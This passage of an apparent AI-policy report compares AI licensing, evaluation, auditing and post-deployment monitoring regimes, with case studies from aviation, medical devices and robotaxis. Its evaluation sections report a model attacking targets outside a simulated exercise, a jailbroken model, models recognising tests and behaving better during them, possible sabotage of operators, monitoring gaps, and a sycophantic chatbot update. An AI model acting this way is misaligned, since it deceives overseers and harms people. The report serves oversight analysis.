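It is hard to say whether officials apply a consistent standard. GPT-5.6 fell short of OpenAI's critical threshold, yet for almost two weeks only users approved by the government could access it. Astra passed the threshold and was due to reach paying customers within days of its launch. Better safeguards, more testing before the announcement or a calmer mood in Washington might explain the difference.

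### Is this a licensing system without a statute?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the US now licenses AI in practice. In its view, the president decides what standards the most powerful models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them, without explicit authority from Congress. It argues that although no single step amounts to a licence, the controls on Anthropic act as a threat behind every later "request".

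In *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy explains how the scheme could become compulsory even without threats. The hacking test is classified, so a developer has to approach the government to find out whether its model is covered. Officials also help choose the trusted partners, which makes participation commercially valuable. After what happened in June, Reddy thinks developers are unlikely to ignore the framework, even though nothing forces them to come forward.

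The White House's reply has some merit. A developer that skips the American process breaks no law. The framework doesn't cover open models, and the government will probably never contact many companies with weaker systems. But the government has shown that it can recall a model and is willing to do so. In practice, the process differs little from a licence for three or four leading developers, but a lot for everyone else. A less cooperative company could release a dangerous model without telling anybody, and officials would have to respond afterwards.

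The Center for American Progress also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It mainly objects to unchecked discretion. It imagines officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has shown that anything like this happened, but an unpublished partner list would make it hard to discover.

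The Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic since February, which gives reason to suspect that the company's treatment was revenge. But OpenAI had better relations with the administration and still had to wait, which suggests that revenge doesn't explain everything. However, OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after its own. The public evidence doesn't show whether the jailbreak, poor communication or the quarrel caused that difference.

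### The two systems compared

| | China's filing | The United States, June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Published measures, binding on all covered services | An export-control letter to Anthropic; a request to OpenAI |
| Criteria | Published, with pass marks | A classified test and an unpublished framework |
| Speed | Often months | An order within days of release; 13 to 19 days until full public access |
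| Appeal | No special procedure; only general administrative law | Nothing to appeal after a request; narrow court review of an export order |
| What officials test | Mostly what the model says | Mostly whether it can hack, and whether its safeguards hold |
| Main political risk | Censorship is part of the test | Officials can favour or punish individual companies |

China does better on the formal qualities that lawyers look for in a licence, because a developer can read the rules and practise the test. But clear rules don't make a system fair if one of their purposes is to control political speech, and officials still have discretion. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2025 that the regulator was holding up AI services from Apple and its partner Alibaba because of the trade war with the United States. Apple Intelligence has been available to Americans since October 2024, but according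 to AppInChina it appeared among the filed services only in July 2026. Part of that delay was because Apple needed time to find a Chinese partner.

The American tests come much closer to covering the dangers that might justify licensing a frontier model, and officials completed them in weeks, but outsiders can't check the decisions. The Fable episode shows that a government can get a leading model withdrawn within hours and that a developer under pressure can fix a specific vulnerability in under three weeks. It doesn't show that the withdrawal prevented an attack. To establish that, the government would have to show that the jailbroken Fable could do something that freely available models could not, which Anthropic denies.

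The Center for American Progress recommends a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional veto to limit officials' discretion. If the government had used a court-supervised pause like the one described earlier, with a limit of, for example, seven days, a court would have heard the dispute over the older models by 19 June, while Fable was still offline.

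## Who tests and audits AI, and who checks the auditors?

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous Fable 5 was, and no independent tester had published results that could settle the argument. Outsiders can check a developer's claims through evaluations, which test what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold, and through audits, which examine the company's conduct.

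Suppose a developer has promised to test every new model for hacking ability before its employees use it, but runs one of these tests three weeks late. An evaluator can measure how well the finished model hacks, but can't tell from this that the developer's own test was late. An auditor could discover the delay from dated logs and interviews without using the model.

| | Evaluation of a model | Audit of a company |
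|---|---|---|
| Typical question | Can the model break into a well-defended network? | Did the company run the tests it promised, and act on the results? |
| Access needed | The model with and without its safeguards, computing power and, for some tests, its weights | Records, logs, access settings, and staff who can speak freely |
| Blind spot | Dangers that nobody thought to test | A weak standard that the company follows perfectly |

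An evaluator who can use only the public version of a model learns mostly about its safeguards. If the model refuses to write an attack, it may or may not be able to write one. This matters because someone who steals the weights can remove the refusals.

### A British test of hacking ability

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of an unusually demanding evaluation on 1 December 2026. It had built Zero Energy, a simulated network belonging to an imaginary company that does sensitive research. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network. A security firm helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weakness planted for models to find.

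Each model started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain control of the research systems without human help.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but it may sometimes fail. If its true success rate were 78%, it would succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). Even that rate would be high enough for an attacker who can try again for $168.

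*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards. The network had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the intrusion. One standard Windows defence was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and a set-up error gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended. The network was also small, with no real users and no cloud services. The result is so a poor guide to what a criminal could do to a particular bank with the public version of the model. But a bigger budget, better tools or a human guide might have made the models more successful. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

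AISI says the results support OpenAI's own "critical" rating for both models. That is a useful check on a company's judgement, although OpenAI also wrote the definition of "critical". AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release, but the public did not see the results until about two weeks after the launch.

Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold out for much longer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that a model first beat the institute's small, weakly defended network only in April. A test that every new model passes can't show which model is more dangerous, so evaluators need to be building the next test before the current one stops working.

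AISI also tests what models tend to do. Before GPT-6 Astra was released, AISI gave it simulated security exercises and checked whether it attacked targets outside the exercise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Language models simulated the environment, so no real system was at risk.

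Other evaluations have been less well contained. AISI deliberately gave models internet access in some tests this year, and later accepted that its own choices had "to some degree" enabled their misbehaviour, CyberScoop reported. OpenAI disclosed that a set-up error at Irregular, a private testing company, had also connected OpenAI's models to the internet. Anyone who accredits evaluators should therefore check how they contain models as well as how skilfully they test them.

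### How the EU can insist on an evaluation

AISI depends on a developer's consent, while the European Commission can insist on examining a general-purpose model. Article 92 of the AI Act allows this if the developer's documents fall short or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. The procedure has four main steps:

1. The AI Office consults the AI Board, which represents the member states.
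2. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.
3. The Commission sends a request for access that gives its legal basis, purpose and reasons, sets a deadline and names the fines for refusing.
4. Commission staff, or independent experts whom the Commission appoints, examine the model.

The experts must be independent of every AI developer. A 2026 implementing regulation sets out the details that Article 92 left open, including how the Commission selects and involves the experts. Outside experts matter because the AI Office has few safety staff.

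An Article 92 evaluation is an investigation, so most models will reach the market without one. The EU's code of practice partly fills this gap by requiring developers to bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exception is understandable while there are few good evaluators, but the Commission should check how hard the developer looked.

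### The White House Accord

The United States has no equivalent power. It has the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that President Trump and executives from six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December.

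| Commitment | Deadline | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent unintended hacking | A plan by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards must be |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 | Whether it can stop a release |
| An outside auditor or evaluator | Hired by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, what to examine and when to finish |
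| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | What follows if it does nothing |

The accord creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who begins work in the summer. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Under the accord, however, the auditors report to the company's own directors.

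Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor might examine controls that it helped to design, or agree to leave out the biggest risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of business ties before work begins, and independent review of the auditors' work. These gaps are real, although Desai's company sells such audits and would probably benefit from the rules.

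Even so, the accord gives people inside these companies a way to raise problems. A safety team with a direct line to the board can report one that a product manager would rather ignore. The signatories also accept that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

### The FRONTIER Act's licensed examiners

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would do much of that. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill grew out of the broader Great American AI Act, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

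The bill has not become law. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced.

The bill would require two kinds of outside check, depending on the developer's size:

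| | Yearly audit | Licensed verification |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | "Large" and "very large" | "Very large" only |
| Main question | Does the company follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and the company's precautions good enough? |
| Examiner | A competent third party with no financial stake in the company | An independent verification organisation with a government licence |
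| Frequency | Once a year | At least every six months |

To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan to the proposed under secretary for AI security. The plan would explain which tests and measures the organisation would use, how it would keep them up to date, how it would deal with faults, and who would do the work. The under secretary could approve the plan only if every part was adequate and the organisation had shown its independence from the AI industry. Applicants would have to report their funding sources and check their staff and leaders for ties to the industry. The under secretary would define exactly what counts as a conflict of interest.

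The organisation would assess the developer's safety framework and how the developer manages, monitors and responds to risks, including risks from models used only inside the company. It could see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, but the report would have to mention any important limits on the organisation's access.

After that, the timetable is short:

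1. The organisation sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time.
2. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will correct any problems.
3. The organisation has another seven days to give its opinion on whether those corrections are enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government a formal response and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

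If new information overturned an earlier conclusion, the organisation would have seven days to report it.

The standard developers must meet is more questionable. Under the bill, precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits but has a 5% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. Few people would accept a 5% chance of catastrophe on those terms, especially if they received little of the benefit. The under secretary could demand a stricter method, but Congress would do better to also set a maximum probability of catastrophe.

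### When an examiner loses its licence

The under secretary would have to revoke an organisation's licence if its plan was misleading, if it departed seriously from the plan, if it lost its independence, or if new technology made its methods obsolete. An organisation would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to fall short, unless it could show that it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

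Officials may hesitate to enforce these strict rules. If only three organisations held licences, closing one could leave several developers without an examiner. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether there were enough organisations and how independent they were.

The bill would also shield licensed organisations from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Without some protection, a small firm could hardly accept work that might expose it to claims worth billions. But this shield would leave loss of the licence as the main penalty for careless work. Making each organisation liable up to a fixed, insurable amount would keep some financial pressure on it.

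### The bill's emergency powers

An organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model. The first order could last up to 45 days, and further orders up to 90 days each. The bill would make this process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would end improvised measures like the letter about Fable 5, at least when officials cite such a risk.

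The developer could ask for a hearing in the Commerce Department, but except for constitutional claims, no court could review the first order until the secretary had issued a final one. The short, court-supervised pause described earlier would be safer.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit or incident-reporting rules about catastrophic risk on AI developers, even for models below the bill's compute threshold. If a small model turned out to be dangerous, the federal rules might not cover it, and California couldn't fill the gap with rules of this kind.

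### Private oversight in exchange for legal protection

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper on supervising companies, proposed a voluntary system in 2025. The government would license private bodies that set safety standards and check whether developers meet them. A developer that joined and met the standards would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. It would lose that protection if it acted recklessly or deceitfully. The government could withdraw a private body's licence for ignoring violations.

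Ball's plan and the FRONTIER Act both rely on licensed private examiners, but the Act would make them compulsory for the biggest developers and would protect examiners, rather than developers, from lawsuits. Ball's plan could start as a voluntary system, and it gives companies a stronger reason to stay than the White House Accord does, because a company that left would lose valuable legal protection.

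Under Ball's proposal, people harmed by misuse might be unable to sue the only defendant with enough money to compensate them, even if the approved safeguards were weak. The private bodies would also compete for members, and the easiest way to attract them is to be lenient. Ball relies on the government to notice this and withdraw licences, which requires good public examiners. A limit on damages would be fairer to victims than complete protection from lawsuits. American law limits nuclear operators' liability in this way, but requires them to carry insurance and share the cost of a major accident.

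### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration left much of the checking of the 737 MAX to Boeing employees because it has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. The agency failed to understand MCAS, a flight-control system that pushed the plane's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Faulty sensor readings led to the crashes of 2018 and 2019. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, but important FAA officials did not know this, and the agency let Boeing leave the system out of the pilots' manual. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the responding employees who did checks for the FAA said they perceived undue pressure.

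In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, made manufacturers disclose safety-critical information, and banned interference with the checks. The FRONTIER Act goes further in one respect, because its examiners would not be the developer's employees. But the FAA's examiners missed a change made after their early reviews, and AI models change far more often than aircraft. The seven-day rule for new information helps only if examiners can continuously see which models a company is using and what it allows those models to do. The under secretary could also order a second assessment to check the first, and doing so regularly would be good practice even when nothing looks wrong.

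### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding huge debts. Congress then banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect auditors.

Experimental evidence also supports assigning and paying auditors independently of the companies they audit, and checking their work. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements.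 These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less.

The FRONTIER Act would bar a large developer from tying its yearly auditor's pay to the audit's results, but each developer would still choose its auditor and its verification organisation. If the government assigned both and paid them from a fund to which all developers contributed, they would have much less reason to please the developer. Rechecking an audit is harder for AI than for pollution, because an engineer can measure a chimney's smoke again but may reasonably disagree with a colleague about a safety case. Rechecking would still work for individual tests, such as whether a model can break into a given network.

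### Standards that companies write themselves

An honest audit can be almost useless if the company chose an easy standard. For example, a developer that promises only to "consider" the risk of cyberattacks can pass by showing the minutes of one meeting where it discussed them. Under the accord, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, which should at least make their audits easier to compare. But they have little reason to choose a standard that would delay their own products.

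The FRONTIER Act would have the under secretary set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them every year. Licensed examiners would then judge whether a framework was adequate, which the yearly audit does not do. Desai's proposal that every report state its scope and limits would also help, because customers could see if a favourable audit had not covered, for example, internal use.

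### Dangers that nobody can measure well

Zero Energy gave a clear result because a model either gained control of the research systems or didn't. Loss of control has no comparable test. If an examiner ran 1,000 realistic trials and the model never tried to sabotage its operators, the true rate of attempts could still be as high as about 0.3% (3 ÷ 1,000, a standard approximation for 95% confidence). If the company then gave the model a million similar tasks a day, it could attempt sabotage as many as about 3,000 times a day.

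Examiners can partly avoid having to know how often a real model would misbehave by testing the company's defences. They can play the part of a disobedient model and see whether the monitoring catches them. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reported finding gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents. Where no good measure exists, an examiner should report the uncertainty instead of giving a pass, and a supervisor could limit the model's permissions until better tests are available.

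### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. An AI model could also detect tests and behave better during them, even if nobody at the company that built it intended this. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked language models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the real test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Humans did better, at 92%, but today's models are much more capable than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

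If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, more tests of the same kind will make examiners more confident without making anybody safer. Examiners can make their tests more realistic by basing them on records of real tasks, and can keep some secret so that developers don't train on them. If they have access to a model's internal workings, they can also weaken the signals it seems to use to recognise tests. When researchers at Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it misbehaved somewhat more often. This is a good reason to give examiners more access than an ordinary customer has. Researchers exposed the problem at Volkswagen by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road. The equivalent for AI is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its behaviour in real use.

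## How are AI products monitored once people use them?

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent trials of a chatbot before release and sees no dangerous answers. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. The earlier sabotage example used the same approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three because after n trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

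Even very rare failures happen often in a popular product. If one conversation in 100,000 goes badly wrong, 10,000 trials will miss the problem about 90% of the time, but a product that handles 100 million conversations a day will have 1,000 such failures daily. The developer would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to rule out that rate. Those trials would also have to resemble what people really ask, which testers can only guess.

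Conditions also change after testing. The hiring assistant learned from CVs that people wrote themselves, and it may rank applicants badly once most of them use chatbots to write theirs. Engineers call this drift. Customers also find new uses, such as setting starting salaries with a score meant for choosing whom to interview. Updates can introduce faults too. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users and praise their bad ideas. OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had given good results, although some expert testers felt something was slightly off. The company withdrew the update within days, after users complained.

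### A monitoring plan for the hiring assistant

From December 2027, the AI Act will require the hiring assistant's developer to monitor it for as long as people use it. *Article 72*, in the AI Act Service Desk's current text, requires the developer to collect and analyse data "actively and systematically", so waiting for complaints won't be enough. The developer must check that the product still meets the requirements it had to meet before sale. Where relevant, the developer must also study how the product interacts with other AI systems, which could include chatbots that applicants use to write their CVs.

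| Stage | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | The developer builds it in | The software records events that could reveal a risk or a substantial modification |
| Everyday use | The employer | It watches the ranking as the instructions explain, and passes relevant information to the developer |
| Warning | The employer | If it has reason to suspect a danger to health, safety or rights, it stops using the product and tells the developer and the authority |
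| Investigation | The developer | It looks for the cause together with the employer, and informs the authority |
| Correction | The developer | It repairs, disables, withdraws or recalls the product, and tells its other customers |

*Article 20*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a developer to correct a product immediately once it has reason to think the product breaks the AI Act's requirements, even if nobody has been harmed. *Article 26*, on the AI Act Service Desk, requires an employer that finds a serious incident to inform the developer first and then the authority.

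The Act is much less specific about the logs. *Article 12*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the match. For other systems, such as hiring software, the developer decides what to record.

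Employers must keep logs for six months, which may be too short to measure the gap between men and women precisely. Measuring it to within three percentage points takes about 3,200 applications, by the earlier calculation, and an employer with 200 applicants a month would have only 1,200 after six months. A developer that combined the logs of fifty such employers would have enough in about ten days. But under the Act this data only "may" come from deployers, so the developer would be wise to include a duty to share it in every contract.

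Logs also can't show how rejected applicants would have done the job. If the assistant wrongly ranks good candidates last, the employer never meets them and has performance records only for the people it hired. Interviewing a small random sample of low-ranked applicants would expose the error, though it would add some interviews.

The European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, is due on 2 September 2027, three months before the duties start for hiring software. The original Act set a deadline of February 2026 for a binding template. Developers that want to build the right logs into their products will have to start before they see the guidance.

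### Watching for misuse

A general-purpose model has no single task to monitor, so its developer mostly looks for forbidden uses. Classifiers like the one Anthropic trained for Fable 5 check requests and answers as they are sent, and can block them. Other software looks for patterns across an account's history, because a criminal can split an attack into requests that each look harmless. Investigators then examine the worst cases and close accounts. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that it had caught someone using its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms.

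Because serious misuse is rare, most alarms are false. Suppose a company handles 100 million conversations a day, and one in a million, or 100 a day, involves serious misuse. A classifier that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce 95 real alarms and about 100,000 false ones each day. If a person needs two minutes to read each flagged conversation, the company would need more than 400 full-time reviewers, who would spend nearly all their time reading harmless questions about poisons in detective novels or faults in the users' own software. A second, slower model that dismisses 99% of the false alarms would reduce them to about 1,000 a day.

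This monitoring still reduces people's privacy, especially since they tell chatbots things they would not tell a doctor. The company must also store conversations long enough to find patterns. Anthropic's Clio tool reduces the loss of privacy by having a model summarise conversations, remove personal details and group similar ones, so that analysts see only groups above a minimum size. Clio works well for discovering new kinds of misuse, but stopping a particular person eventually requires someone to look at that person's account.

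Developers then have to decide when to call the police. In June 2025 OpenAI closed an account for content about violence, but didn't report it to any authority because it judged that the content didn't show an imminent and credible threat. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. A lower threshold for reporting might have prevented this, but it would also have sent the police to many people who were writing fiction or venting anger. A private company shouldn't set that threshold alone. At the least, supervisors could require developers to publish how many conversations their staff read, how long the company keeps conversations, and how many users it reports.

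### Medical AI

Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show the FDA that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale. This doesn't require a trial that follows new patients. Software that looks for strokes in brain scans, for example, can qualify with tests on old scans. By July 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, according to TechTarget.

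Makers often want to retrain such software after clearance, and the FDA can approve a plan for future changes in advance. In the plan, the maker has to describe each change, explain how it will carry out and test the change, and assess the benefits and risks. The plan for the stroke software might let the maker retrain it on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it still finds at least 90% of the strokes in a test set that the engineers never train on. This is a good arrangement for foreseeable changes, but a plan for new scanners wouldn't let the maker add tumour detection.

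Once a device is in use, its maker must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the FDA. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker. Doctors and patients can report problems too. The FDA publishes many of these reports, but they depend on somebody noticing that the software was at fault. If stroke software misses a bleed and the radiologist misses it too, the hospital may record a human error.

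Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Their paper, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2025), found that 60 devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls. Wrong diagnoses or measurements caused 109 of the recalls. Seventy-nine recalls (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all 510(k) devices. When the study ended, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

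Devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, medical specialty and period of clearance. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suspect that investors push these companies to launch early. Another possible explanation is that large companies have more customers to notice faults and more staff to file the paperwork.

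The study can't show that missing validation caused the recalls, and it relied on public summaries, so some makers may have run tests they didn't report. It also left out software updates that makers didn't label as recalls, so it probably undercounts faults. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency was "not able to confirm" the numbers. Even so, one would expect early recalls if tests on old data miss problems that appear in ordinary hospitals. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming evidence. This seems better than requiring a long trial of every device, because useful software could still reach patients quickly and its maker would have a firm deadline to prove that it works.

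### Driverless cars

In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for each stage of putting self-driving vehicles on the road: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial use. The current rules require 50,000 miles of testing at each of the first two stages for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The company must also prepare a safety case, which the DMV may discuss with outside experts (Sidley, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Robotaxi companies must also satisfy the state's Public Utilities Commission (Covington, 2026).

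The mileage requirement can only rule out bad systems. By the rule of three, a car that causes no injuries in 50,000 miles might still injure someone about every 17,000 miles, which is not much more than a typical American drives in a year. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per 80 million miles, so a company would need roughly 240 million miles without a death to show that its cars do better. Only monitoring on public roads can provide that much evidence.

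Since 2021, a federal order has required companies to report certain crashes involving vehicles with automated driving features to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the reports. California also collects data on system failures, hard braking, stranded vehicles and miles driven. Mileage is essential for judging crash counts, because ten crashes would be alarming over a million miles but very good over a billion.

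A crash in October 2023 showed how much a supervisor can depend on the company's own account. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, effective immediately. It said the vehicles were unsafe and the company had not disclosed the dragging at their first meeting, which Cruise disputed. Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country two days after the suspension, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

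Alphabet's Waymo is now the largest robotaxi company. According to its own figures, its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Compared with average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities, they had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death (about 3 instead of an expected 58) and 82% fewer in which an airbag opened. A count as small as three could be low partly by chance, but if the estimate for human drivers is right, the true reduction in serious crashes is probably about 85% or more.

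Waymo chose that estimate, although outsiders can check its crash counts against the reports it must file with NHTSA. Insurance claims offer a partial check, because injured people file them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. The reductions were 86% and 90% against newer cars with modern driver assistance. But Waymo's staff and the insurer Swiss Re carried out that comparison together. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files federal crash reports, but it compares the kinds of crashes and does not measure how often they happen. The case that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers is strong, but it would be stronger if a public body chose the benchmark and did the calculation.

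A product can also perform well on average and still repeat the same fault. In May 2026, several Waymo cars drove into construction zones on freeways. The DMV imposed restrictions, and in June the company recalled almost 4,000 vehicles (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). Eight more incidents in closed lanes followed between 1 October and 6 November. On 9 November, three cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 where people were working.

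Two days later, the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reported that the ban would last until the company showed it had fixed the problem. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. Nobody was hurt. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, noted that the company still had no fix beyond keeping the cars off freeways.

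A software update in late 2025 may also have failed to stop Waymo cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. NHTSA is investigating because most of the violations came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Supervisors should therefore treat a software repair as unproven until it is tested, however confident the company is. The DMV's freeway ban also shows the value of a power to restrict only the use that has gone wrong. It left Waymo's city service running, so passengers kept most of the benefit while the company worked on a solution.

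### What chatbots and agents lack

Medical software and robotaxis are comparatively easy to monitor because each has a defined use, its harms can be counted, and somebody is required to report them.

| | Defined use | Harm that can be counted | Who must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical AI | Stated in its clearance | Injuries, missed diagnoses | The maker and hospitals |
| Driverless cars | Driving in permitted places | Crashes per million miles | The company |
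| Chatbots | Almost anything | Few; much harm happens in private | Usually nobody |
| Agents | Whatever the user delegates | Deleted files or break-ins, if somebody notices | Developers, for some of the most serious incidents |

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A company can log every file an agent deletes and every payment it makes, and compare the number of mistakes with the number of tasks. The resulting record may come close to the one that robotaxis produce. But even a complete chatbot transcript often doesn't show whether the conversation did any harm, because that depends on what the user did or felt afterwards.

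### Companion chatbots

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, a general chatbot that he had come to confide in. According to their complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help. If the complaint is right about the flags, OpenAI detected the danger but had no adequate procedure for acting on it.

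State legislators responded quickly, introducing nearly 100 bills on chatbots in 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* that twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The laws differ a good deal, but their common themes are telling users that they are talking to a machine, following a protocol when someone mentions suicide, protecting minors, and not letting a bot pose as a licensed professional such as a therapist.

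California and New York have since gone further to protect children. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that a Californian law signed in September 2026 requires companies either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors. New York's new law bans twelve categories of unsafe features for minors, including bots that pretend to be human or encourage self-harm. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) adds that companies must offer several ways to check age, including at least one that doesn't need a government identity document, and must delete the age data afterwards. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Adults will have to give up some privacy or accept a more restricted chatbot, which may be justified if the protections work.

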